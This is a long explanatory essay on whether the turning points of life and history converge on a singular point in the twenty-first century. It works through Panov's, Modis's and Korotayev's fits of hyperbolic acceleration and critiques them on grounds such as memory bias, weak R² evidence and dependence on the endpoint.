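# Is civilisation near a singular point in the rate of evolution, and what would a change of mode look like?

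## What does it mean to say that the rate of evolution is approaching a singular point?

Life on Earth has had a few major turning points: the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion in which the modern groups of animals appeared, the first stone tools, farming, cities, and the Industrial Revolution. The early ones are hundreds of millions or billions of years apart, while the recent ones are separated by centuries or decades. Since the 1990s, several researchers have argued that these gaps shrink in a regular pattern, along a curve that cannot continue past some date in the first half of the twenty-first century. They call that date the singular point, or the singularity. Most of them work in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity as one continuous history.

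Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, trace the idea of a singular point to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later researchers tried to quantify this idea.

The "rate of evolution" here is the number of turning points per year, calculated as one divided by the number of years between two successive turning points. A gap of 1,000 years, for example, gives a rate of 0.001 per year. The rate does not measure mutation or how fast species change. Saying that it is approaching a singular point means that it grows according to a particular law, which is easiest to understand by comparison with a more familiar one.

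### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when its yearly growth is a fixed share of its size:

dx/dt = ax

If x grows at 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, whether from one to two or from a million to two million. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth has one more factor of x:

dx/dt = ax²

Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, which is now ax instead of a, so it doubles when x doubles. The extra factor of x usually represents a feedback, such as more people making more inventions, which then feed more people.

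To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side, dx/x² = a dt, and integrate from a starting size x₀ at time zero. The result is 1/x = 1/x₀ − at. The quantity 1/x therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time, t* = 1/(ax₀). Turning the fraction over gives

x = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/a.

As t nears t*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x grows past every finite level. Mathematicians call t* a singularity of the curve. x doubles whenever the time left until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

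The table follows two quantities that both start at 1 and both need 100 years for their first doubling.

| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
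| 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 199.8 |

The exponential column can continue indefinitely, but the hyperbolic column never gets past year 200, however many rows we add.

Rising growth rates are not enough to produce such an end date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on feedback loops in AI research, gives the general test, which is to add up the time that each small gain in size takes, all the way to infinity, and see whether the total is finite. The total is finite for dx/dt = ax² but infinite for dx/dt = x log x. In the second case, the percentage growth rate rises for ever and x outgrows every exponential, yet x is still finite at every date. Anyone who wants to infer a singular point from history therefore has to show that growth accelerates fast enough to make the total time finite.

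### The same law for a series of events

Turning points are dates, not sizes, so the law needs a second form. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, supplied it. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, wrote the date of turning point number n as

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here T is the time from event zero to the singular point, and α is the acceleration coefficient, the factor by which each gap between events is shorter than the one before.

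If α = 2, T = 1,600 years and the singular point is in the year 1600, the first five events, numbered 0 to 4, look like this.

| Event (n) | Year | Years left until t* | Gap to the next event | Rate (events per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 | 1/800 |
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 1/400 |
| 2 | 1200 | 400 | 200 | 1/200 |
| 3 | 1400 | 200 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 4 | 1500 | 100 | 50 | 1/50 |

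Each event falls halfway between its predecessor and the year 1600, so infinitely many events fit before 1600, and the formula places none after it.

In every row the gap is half of the time left, so the rate is 2/(t* − t). This is the same hyperbola, x = C/(t* − t), with C = 2. For other values of α, only the constant changes, to C = α/(α − 1).

The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted the rate in this second form in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* and obtained a constant close to 2. He illustrates the curve with a singular point in 2029, which gives about one turning point per century around 1829, one per millennium around the year 29, and one per hundred thousand years 200,000 years before the singular point. The rate rises tenfold each time the distance to the singular point falls by a factor of ten.

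The constancy of α matters because shrinking gaps between events do not always add up to a finite time. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor do: two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years. But the sum of gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, so events spaced that way never reach a singular point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this to rounds of a feedback loop and adds that any lower limit on the length of a round, however small, rules out a singular point. For turning points, the equivalent condition is that α stays above 1 by a steady margin up to the end. Panov estimated α at 2.67 ± 0.15 from his own list of events, and the singular point at 2004 ± 15 years.

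### The singular point and the "technological singularity"

Most readers will know the word "singularity" in another sense. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He distinguished this from von Neumann's remark, which he took to be about ordinary progress. Vinge relied on trends in computer hardware for his timing, but the event does not require hyperbolic growth, since a single invention could bring it about even in a world that had been growing steadily.

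In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the word with the function y = 1/x, which has a singular point at x = 0, but says that the growth rates he has in mind will remain finite and that, mathematically, there will be no rupture. This is consistent with the law he proposes, which is exponential, or at most "double" exponential (the growth rate itself grows exponentially), since neither curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Korotayev objects that the events on Kurzweil's charts lie along a hyperbola. On that analysis, Kurzweil did not recognise that his data had a true singular point at about 2029.

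Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity". They include an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to new forms of organisation, and an inflection point at which acceleration turns into deceleration. Another is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, though Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible. He worried that critics take this mathematical meaning for the only one and dismiss everything else as unphysical.

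The opposite mistake, which is at least as tempting, is to treat the hyperbola's end date as confirming somebody's forecast for superhuman AI because the two dates are close. The hyperbola is fitted to fossils, stone tools and revolutions, and contains no information about what machines people will build, so the coincidence would still need an explanation.

### The argument in steps

In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov concludes from the shortening phases of evolution that the law of evolution must now change. Spelled out, his argument has five steps, each with a different kind of evidence bearing on it.

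1. The acceleration is real. This depends on dates from geology, palaeontology, archaeology and written history, and on a defensible rule for what counts as a turning point.
2. The acceleration follows a hyperbola. This is a matter of curve fitting, and the hyperbola has to do better than other accelerating curves.
3. The hyperbola ends about now. The evidence is the estimated value of t*, its margin of error, and any agreement between series that researchers compiled independently.
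4. Nothing real becomes infinite. The support comes from physics and economics: energy and materials are finite, and every process takes some time.
5. So the law must change about now. This is a deduction from the other four, though recent data can show whether the change has already begun.

Panov wrote that no exact method exists for selecting the events in step 1, and he offered his list as a hypothesis. Errors in dating the events matter much less. He estimated that each date could move by up to 30% of its distance from the present without harming the analysis.

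The standard check for step 2 is to plot the data on scales where the expected pattern is a straight line. Panov plotted the logarithm of the time remaining until t* against each event's number in the sequence. If α is constant, the points lie on a straight line whose slope gives α. Korotayev plotted the rate of evolution against the time remaining, both on logarithmic scales, where a hyperbola becomes a straight line and an exponential curve bends.

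Much of the support for step 3 comes from a separate series, world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated this series and found that it would reach infinity in November 2026. The dates do not match exactly, and some have passed, so Panov treats the singularity as a period, roughly the first half of this century.

Hardly anyone disputes step 4. Panov himself calls the infinite value a mathematical artefact. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as marking the point where the model must fail.

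The weaker inference is from step 4 to step 5. An infinity at t* means that the law must change by t*, but it may change well before then. World population, for example, departed from its hyperbola decades before its singular point. "About now" in step 5 must therefore include the possibility that the law changed some time ago, which makes the argument weaker as a forecast but doesn't affect its logic.

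The five steps also cannot settle what the new law will be. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a continuing debate over whether the rate of change will accelerate further, slow down, flatten or collapse, and they stress that a trend towards a singularity does not mean that the singularity will happen. Panov presented the formula as a description of observed facts, not a theory of evolution, and thought it unsuitable for serious predictions about the far future. The formula can give the latest date at which it will stop working, but predicting what follows requires knowing what drove the acceleration, which the formula does not explain.

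### Three readings of "endpoint"

Panov and colleagues write that humanity may be at the "end point" of the second arm of evolution. Their first arm is the slowing sequence of events after the Big Bang, from particles to galaxies, stars and planets. The second is the accelerating sequence of life, humans and civilisation. A sentence such as "our era is the endpoint of social evolution" can mean three different things.

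The most modest interpretation is that the long acceleration ends. It is the only one that follows directly from the mathematics, provided that the first four steps hold, and even then only the hyperbolic form of the acceleration has to stop. The rate of evolution could settle at one turning point every few decades for thousands of years, fall, or keep rising exponentially, since an exponential curve has no singular point.

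A bolder claim is that human society will cease to be the leading form of evolution. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Panov and colleagues leave the matter open. An AI capable of developing itself might evolve in isolation from its makers, or people and machines might form a single system that includes human minds. Predicting either outcome requires assumptions about what machines can do and how they will relate to their makers. The shortening intervals between history's turning points are not evidence for or against those assumptions.

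The last reading is that civilisation reaches a final state, after which little of importance changes. This is usually modelled with the logistic or S-shaped curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, in which X is the stock of knowledge, r sets the speed of growth and K is a ceiling. Sandberg notes that a ceiling could exist if nature held only a finite number of useful facts. The singularity would then be a historically brief transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Vinge described a similar outcome if machine intelligence never arrives, in which hardware performance levels off and people enjoy a golden age that is also an end of progress.

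This reading depends entirely on K, and no fit to past turning points can establish that K exists, let alone its size. On a logistic curve, growth is fastest when X is half of K, so half of all there is to know would still lie ahead when the acceleration stopped. Panov does not accept the final state either. He expects other forms of cognition or culture to replace science in its leading role in the development of civilisation.

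## Do the great turning points of life and history converge on our time?

The case for a singular point rests mainly on two lists of turning points. Panov compiled one in Moscow, and the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled the other in Geneva at almost the same time. In 2018 Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to both lists and found that the two curves end only two years apart.

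### Panov's list

The idea that the gaps shrink by a regular factor is older than both lists, and Panov credits three predecessors. In 1994 the historian Igor Diakonoff observed that social evolution had been speeding up since the Neolithic and inferred a "singularity of history" in the near future, but he did not estimate the factor. In 1996 the economist Graeme Snooks put it at 3 for the growth of life through both genetic and technological change, and the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed 2.5 to 3 for the human lineage over the last four to five million years.

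Panov extended the pattern back to the origin of life. In his scheme, a turning point is a revolution through which the biosphere, or later civilisation, overcomes a crisis. He took the biological events from palaeontology and the historical ones from Diakonoff and Kapitza, who had both already concluded that history accelerates. The table gives the dates from the Russian version of his list, using the midpoint where he gave a range.

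| No. | Turning point | Date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 950 million |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 550 million years ago | 315 million |
| 3 | Reptiles dominate the land | 235 million years ago | 169 million |
| 4 | Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 43.5 million |
| 5 | Apes diversify | 22.5 million years ago | 18.1 million |
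| 6 | Human lineage separates from the apes | 4.4 million years ago | 2.6 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 1.15 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 years ago | 250,000 |
| 9 | Standardised symmetrical tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 years ago | 85,000 |
| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic, art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 |
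| 12 | Farming | 10,500 years ago | 5,000 |
| 13 | Cities, states, writing | 3500 BCE | 2,850 |
| 14 | Empires, Axial Age | 650 BCE | 1,165 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | 515 CE | 985 |
| 16 | Printing, first industrial revolution | 1500 | 335 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 41 |
| 19 | End of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | – |

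The gaps shrink unevenly. The gap after event 6 is a seventh of the one before it, while the gap after event 9 is slightly longer than the one before it. Over the whole list, though, the gaps fall from 2.5 billion years to 41 years in eighteen steps, an average factor of about 2.7 per step. That agrees with the α of 2.67 that Panov obtained by adjusting α, T and t* together to find the best fit to all the dates. He noticed that his value is close to the mathematical constant e (2.718) and left open whether this means anything.

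Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, infers from this regularity that the crises came from inside the evolving system and that outside shocks were secondary. His reason is that the transitions kept to a regular pattern for four billion years while continents drifted, meteorites fell and volcanoes erupted. The 66-million-year entry is a problem for this argument. Most geologists think an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. If so, the date of that event did not depend on the state of the biosphere, and it must lie near the line either by chance or because the fit is loose enough to allow a wide range of dates.

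Panov also applied the law to a period outside his list, the chemical evolution that led to life. Multiplying the first gap, 2.5 billion years, by α (2.67) gives about 6.7 billion years for this stage, and extending the fitted line gives 5.5 billion. On Earth it took less than 0.2 billion years. Panov kept the law and proposed that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life, or its precursors, then spread through the galaxy. He may be right, but without separate evidence of that spread, the mismatch is at least as much evidence against the law as it is for life from elsewhere.

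### Modis's milestones and Kurzweil's charts

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, drew on thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources and merged similar events into 28 clusters, starting with the Big Bang. Kurzweil plotted them in 2005, and Korotayev analysed 27 of them, leaving out the Big Bang and starting with the Milky Way. They include the origin of life (4 billion years ago), the first flowering plants (139 million), the first stone tools (2.2 million), agriculture (11,000) and the Industrial Revolution (225). The last cluster, dated five years before 2000, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

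Modis wanted to measure complexity, and he assumed that all his milestones were equally important. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, spells out the reasoning for a newer list of fourteen milestones from fire to AI, in which he already sees the shortening of the gaps slow down. The importance of a milestone is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If importance is always the same amount I, the complexity added is

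ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. Apart from the constant I, this is one divided by the gap, so Modis's "complexity jump" and Panov's "rate of evolution" are the same quantity.

Kurzweil made several charts of this kind. Each plots the time to the next event against the time before the present on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. Some critics suspected that he had chosen points to fit the line. He replied that he had also used lists by people who were not trying to prove or disprove his case, including Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most of these sources did not discuss acceleration. One chart in *The Six Epochs* superimposes fifteen such lists, two of them by Modis, and the band of points is thicker but still straight.

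Kurzweil nonetheless described the pattern as exponential, most likely because he misapplied a rule of thumb. He told readers that a straight line on a logarithmic graph is exponential growth and, a few sentences later, introduced his chart of evolution, which is logarithmic on both axes. The rule holds only when the time axis is evenly spaced. When time is logarithmic too, a straight line with a slope of one indicates a hyperbola, because each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time before the present.

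Kurzweil's figure for the current pace may have hidden the difference between his law and Korotayev's hyperbola. He held that the rate of paradigm shifts (his term for turning points) was doubling every decade. On the hyperbola, which has a singular point in 2029, the rate in 2005 needed twelve years to double, so the two laws nearly agreed when Kurzweil was writing. They disagree about the past and the future because the hyperbola's doubling time was a century in 1829 and keeps shrinking.

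The word "exponential" can also mislead in Modis's work. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his milestones and preferred the logistic, on which growth in complexity peaks at about the present. According to his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which he has seen. Counting from the Internet in 1995, the gaps between these dates are 13, 7 and 3 years. Because the gaps roughly halve each time, the dates converge on about 2021. A curve can therefore be exponential when plotted against milestone number and hyperbolic when plotted against time.

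Kurzweil rejected any attempt to read an end date off his charts. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. Drum added the email to Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). Kurzweil repeated the point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), writing that the charts show only that evolution has accelerated. He is right about his own charts, because their time axis counts years before the present and so can't show future dates. Korotayev avoided this limit by counting the years from an unknown date and estimating that date from the data.

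### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found Kurzweil's selection of events a little more convincing than Modis's, but used Modis's milestones because he could not trace the data behind Kurzweil's. The calculation has three steps.

1. Turn the gaps into rates. Modis puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before it. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 turning points a year.
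2. Choose the singular point. For any candidate t*, each event lies a certain number of years before it. The method of least squares selects the t* for which the rates lie closest to a smooth curve, measured by the sum of the squared deviations.
3. Fit a power law, y = C/(t* − t)^β, in which y is the rate. The exponent β is free, so the data could have favoured a steeper or flatter curve. The simple hyperbola is the case β = 1.

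For the Modis–Kurzweil series the best date was 2029 and the exponent came out at 1.003. Korotayev rounded it to 1, which gives

y = 2.054/(2029 − t), with R² = 0.9989.

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The same procedure on Panov's list gave an exponent of 1.01 and

y = 1.886/(2027 − t), with R² = 0.9991.

The rate is about two divided by the number of years left, which gives the earlier figures of one turning point per millennium around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. The "two" depends partly on a convention, because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its gap. His colleague Alexey Fomin found that assigning it to the middle brings the constant closer to one. The shape of the curve stays the same.

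The next table compares some of Modis's gaps with the ones that the first formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next milestone | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
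| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The most striking fact in the proponents' favour is that a formula with two constants roughly matches gaps ranging from two billion years down to 45 years. But the formula can have an R² of 0.999 and still miss individual gaps by a lot, because the rates in this series differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. The 50% miss for the stone tools in the table, for example, hardly lowers the R².

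In the slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev also fitted an exponential curve to the Modis–Kurzweil series for comparison, and its R² was only 0.28. This settles the narrow dispute with Kurzweil, since a curve with one fixed doubling time cannot describe both the Cambrian and the twentieth century. But the comparison is a weak test of the hyperbola, because Korotayev did not include curves whose growth rate also rises yet that never reach infinity, such as the double exponential that Kurzweil mentions.

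### How independent are the two lists?

Korotayev's main defence of the lists of turning points is that two people who did not know of each other's work compiled lists that produce almost the same equation, which neither had fitted to his own data. He had serious doubts when he first saw their calculations, and began to take the lists seriously only when he found this agreement. He still has many complaints about how the events were chosen, described and dated.

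Modis's bibliography does not overlap with the one for Panov's Russian list. Modis named eleven sources, all in English. Panov cited thirty works, including eighteen by Russian scientists and nine translations into Russian. Korotayev used Panov's Russian list because the English paper adds four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Panov first read Modis's paper in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

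The lists also differ in length, with 27 entries in one and 20 in the other. Korotayev counts only one event, the origin of life, that has roughly the same name and date in both. He calls the correlation between the lists "really weak" for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, shown below.

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs, 210 million | Reptiles dominate the land, 235 million |
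| First flowering plants, 139 million | – |
| First primates, asteroid, mass extinction, 54.6 million | Mammals replace dinosaurs, 66 million |
| First hominids, 28.5 million | Apes diversify, 22.5 million |
| First orangutan, 16.5 million | – |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge, 5.1 million | Human lineage separates, 4.4 million |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million | First stone tools, 1.8 million |
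| *Homo sapiens*, 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus*, 650,000 |
| Fire, 325,000 | Standardised tools, 400,000 |
| Differentiation of human DNA types, 200,000 | – |

Lined up this way, the lists look less independent than Korotayev suggests. Each of Panov's seven entries has a counterpart in Modis's list within about 27% of its date, and Panov held that his dates could move by 30% without affecting the result. Several rows plainly show the same event under different names. The separate bibliographies rule out copying, but scientists may still share an idea of which episodes matter, and that alone could make the curves similar.

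Korotayev's later version of the analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, adds a third list, by his frequent co-author Leonid Grinin. Grinin dated the main transitions in technology alone, and these also follow a hyperbola closely. He recognises almost twice as many transitions since the start of farming as Panov does, and his α is lower, close to the square root of e (about 1.65). This is the expected result, because if an author adds one event inside every gap, the factor per step falls to its square root, while the singular point can stay where it was. The value of α therefore reflects how finely an author divides history, and only the constancy of α bears on whether a singular point exists.

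The same paper links the lists to population. For the human part of Panov's list, the rate of evolution and the world's population have a correlation of 0.997. Fomin found that the population multiplied by roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive turning points, which is close to the α of 2.67. Korotayev explains the match by the feedback between population and invention. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it, because any two quantities that climb steeply towards about the same date will correlate strongly. The explanation also cannot apply to the 99.9% of the list's time span that came before humans.

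### How far the date moves

Nazaretyan writes that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, working independently with different sources and mathematics, found the same law of acceleration, and that extending it leads to a turning point around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev points out that Snooks did not try to calculate a singular point, that Kurzweil did not formally extrapolate the hyperbola, and that the date Panov calculated from his whole series was 2004, about half a century earlier than Nazaretyan claims.

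Other researchers calculated different dates. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams made what Korotayev believes was the first such calculation. Using only human history, he got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. In 2001, before Modis or Panov had published their dates, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko published a date of 1981. He took the years since 1981 to be a period of slowing evolution. The table lists their results beside the later ones.

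| Analysis | Data | Singular point |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Grinchenko | His own series of stages in evolution | 1981 |
| Panov | His whole list | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list, gaps turned into rates | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's milestones, gaps turned into rates | 2029 |
| Korotayev's slides | Human history from the Middle Palaeolithic, Panov's formula | 2064 |

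Panov and Korotayev started from the same events, but their methods gave dates for the singular point 23 years apart. Panov's formula uses each event's number in the sequence and requires one α for the whole series, whereas Korotayev ignores the numbering and compares each gap with the time left. Korotayev's result of 2027 falls outside Panov's margin of error, which ends in 2019. The choice of period matters even more, since Panov's formula gives a date 60 years later for human history alone than for the full series.

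This is because old events barely constrain t* directly. Moving the singular point from 2004 to 2064 lengthens the distance to the first cave art, 40,000 years ago, by 0.15%, but it more than doubles the distance to 1950. The estimated date therefore depends heavily on the last few events, whose importance is hardest to judge so soon afterwards. Earlier events affect it only through α, which they share with the recent ones.

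Korotayev also gives little weight to the agreement between 2027 and 2029. He attributes much of the closeness of the dates to coincidence and finds the match in the exponents more impressive. He does not expect the rate to keep following the formula, which predicts about one turning point a year by the start of 2027. He interprets the singular point as a sign that the acceleration gives way to a slowdown.

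The lists thus support a convergence on our time only loosely. Apart from Adams's earlier date, the results range from 1981 to 2064. That window is very narrow in a history of four billion years, but it is as long as a human life, which is much too wide for anyone living in it to tell from these dates whether the change is still ahead.

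## Is the convergence a fact about history or a product of how the lists are made?

Panov and Modis both compiled their lists around the year 2000, and on both lists the turning points get closer together as they approach that year. History may really have accelerated, but people also know more about recent events than about distant ones and tend to find them more important. Any list made on that basis would have more closely spaced turning points near its compiler's own time.

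Panov's labels for his events show how a change of scale can have this effect. His Cambrian, reptile and mammal revolutions are the beginnings of geological eras. His next two events, the spread of the apes and the separation of the human lineage, are the beginnings of periods, which are subdivisions of eras. Soon afterwards he switches to archaeological periods, which researchers distinguish by their stone tools. If Panov had counted geological periods throughout, he would have added seven boundaries between the Cambrian explosion and the end of the dinosaurs. The nine periods in that stretch lasted about 25 to 80 million years each, and the later ones are no shorter than the earlier ones. Panov could answer, perhaps rightly, that most of these boundaries were not revolutions, but he had no exact rule for deciding.

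The evidence is also scarcer for older events. Panov describes the first 2 to 2.5 billion years of life as free of great shocks. For most of that time the only life was microbial, and microbes left so few fossils that researchers could easily miss a major upheaval.

### How memory could produce a hyperbola

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber presented his own list and then explained why readers should distrust it. The interval between breakthroughs in computing seemed to him to halve each time. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer came about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers about a century after that, and the World Wide Web after another half-century, in 1990. If the pattern continued, the next breakthrough would come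 around 2015 and the series would reach its end point between 2030 and 2040.

He found the same halving in human history as a whole, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. The table converts his lifetimes into calendar years.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Year | Schmidhuber's events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,920 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,440 BCE | Bow and arrow |
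| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3080 BCE | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol empire, voyages of exploration, Renaissance |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
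| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of little more than 10%. He said that he was born in 1963, was very interested in seeing the end point, and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He might therefore have picked the patterns that suited his wishes. He suspected the same of the historians whose lists Kurzweil had used, because they were all contemporary.

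To show what an earlier age might have found, he imagined a historian in 1525 who could have listed Western printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the dates converge around 1540.

Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give the same amount of memory to each doubling of distance into the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago get as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second interval is twice as long. He put this forward as a question and offered no measurements of how societies remember.

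Suppose people follow this rule and remember k turning points from each doubling of time before the present. The interval from 2τ years ago to τ years ago lasts τ years, so the average rate within it is k/τ. This is the hyperbola x = C/(t* − t), with t* at the moment of remembering. A habit of memory could therefore produce the same curve as an acceleration of history. To match Panov's α of 2.67, people would only need to remember about seven events for every ten doublings.

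In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from Kurzweil's charts. Drum had extended one of these charts to 2005 for the Washington Monthly, and the result implied that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity happening then, and that people in 3006 will still see one approaching.

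Kelly's reasoning holds for an exponential curve, which looks equally steep from every point on it. A hyperbola, however, has a fixed end date. If Franklin had used today's list of events up to 1800, and the singular point lay in 2027, he would have seen the gaps level off at about 120 years instead of shrinking to nothing. He would have found a singularity in his own time only if he had added events that seemed momentous in 1800 but that later compilers left out. Kelly's conclusion therefore depends on Schmidhuber's claim about memory, which makes the conclusion testable. If memory produces the pattern, the singular point should fall later in lists compiled later.

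### What the exponent and the close fit add

The exponents close to 1 that impressed Korotayev follow from the spacing of the events. In Panov's law, event n comes T/αⁿ years before the singular point and the next event comes T/αⁿ⁺¹ years before it. The gap between them is

T/αⁿ − T/αⁿ⁺¹ = (t* − tₙ)(α − 1)/α

so the rate is

rate = [α/(α − 1)]/(t* − tₙ)

The time left, t* − tₙ, appears to the first power, so the exponent is exactly 1 for every value of α. For the exponent to be 1.1, the gap as a share of the time left would have to change about sixfold between the origin of life and 1950. An exponent near 1 means that this share changed little, which Panov's finding of a roughly constant α had already shown.

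The R² of 0.999 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities in the fit are not independent. The time left at any event includes the gap to the next event. When gaps shrink quickly, that gap makes up most of the time left, so the two quantities must rise and fall together.

Panov's dates show how much irregularity this can hide. The time left until 2027 shrinks by a factor of 1.6 in one step and 5.1 in another. On a perfect hyperbola, the time left divided by the gap would be constant. Here it varies only between 1.2 and 2.6, which is hardly noticeable across nearly eight powers of ten. Even if the factors were random numbers between 1.5 and 10, the R² would typically be above 0.99.

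R² also barely changes with the choice of t*. Repeating Korotayev's fit to Panov's list with the singular point fixed in 2060 still gives an R² of 0.999, and fixing it in 2100 gives about 0.998. The typical distance of the points from the line is more informative. It is about a quarter larger for 2100 than for 2027, so the data favour the earlier date, but much less decisively than an R² of 0.999 suggests.

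A different fitting method moves the dates considerably. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and obtained about 2016 ± 3 for Panov's and 2058 ± 18 for Modis's. Part of the difference arises because they mistakenly counted Modis's dates back from 2020, whereas he counted from 2000. Correcting this gives about 2038 for Modis's list.

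The 2016 date depends heavily on one gap. Bellina and colleagues made the curve pass through the rate for 1950, which they calculated from the 40 years between the information revolution and the end of the communist bloc. If they had ended the list with an event in 2000, the same formula would have given about 2032. They acknowledge that the date depends strongly on the chosen endpoint and conclude that it is almost impossible to estimate reliably.

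Their further claim, that the singular point disappears if the series advances in steps instead of along a smooth curve, is less convincing. They calculated the next milestones in Modis's series one by one, got 2045 and 2065, and pointed out that the second date lies beyond the singular point. But each gap in their calculation is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so if they had continued, their milestones would have converged on a later singular point, at about 2103.

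### A test on Panov's dates

If Panov's law is right, any two successive turning points are enough to calculate the singular point. The gap between them is α − 1 times the time left after the later one, so

t* = later date + gap/(α − 1)

The table applies this formula, with α = 2.67, to Panov's dates from the first cities onwards. Neither Panov nor Korotayev made this calculation. The third column uses the midpoints of Panov's date ranges, and the last column shows the earliest and latest results that the ranges allow.

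| Successive turning points | Gap (years) | Implied singular point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (3500 BCE) to Axial Age (650 BCE) | 2,850 | 1057 | 517–1596 |
| Axial Age to Middle Ages (515 CE) | 1,165 | 1213 | 939–1486 |
| Middle Ages to printing (1500) | 985 | 2090 | 1941–2239 |
| Printing to steam and electricity (1835) | 335 | 2036 | 1998–2074 |
| Steam and electricity to information revolution (1950) | 115 | 2019 | 2016–2022 |
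| Information revolution to end of communist bloc (1991) | 41 | 2016 | – |

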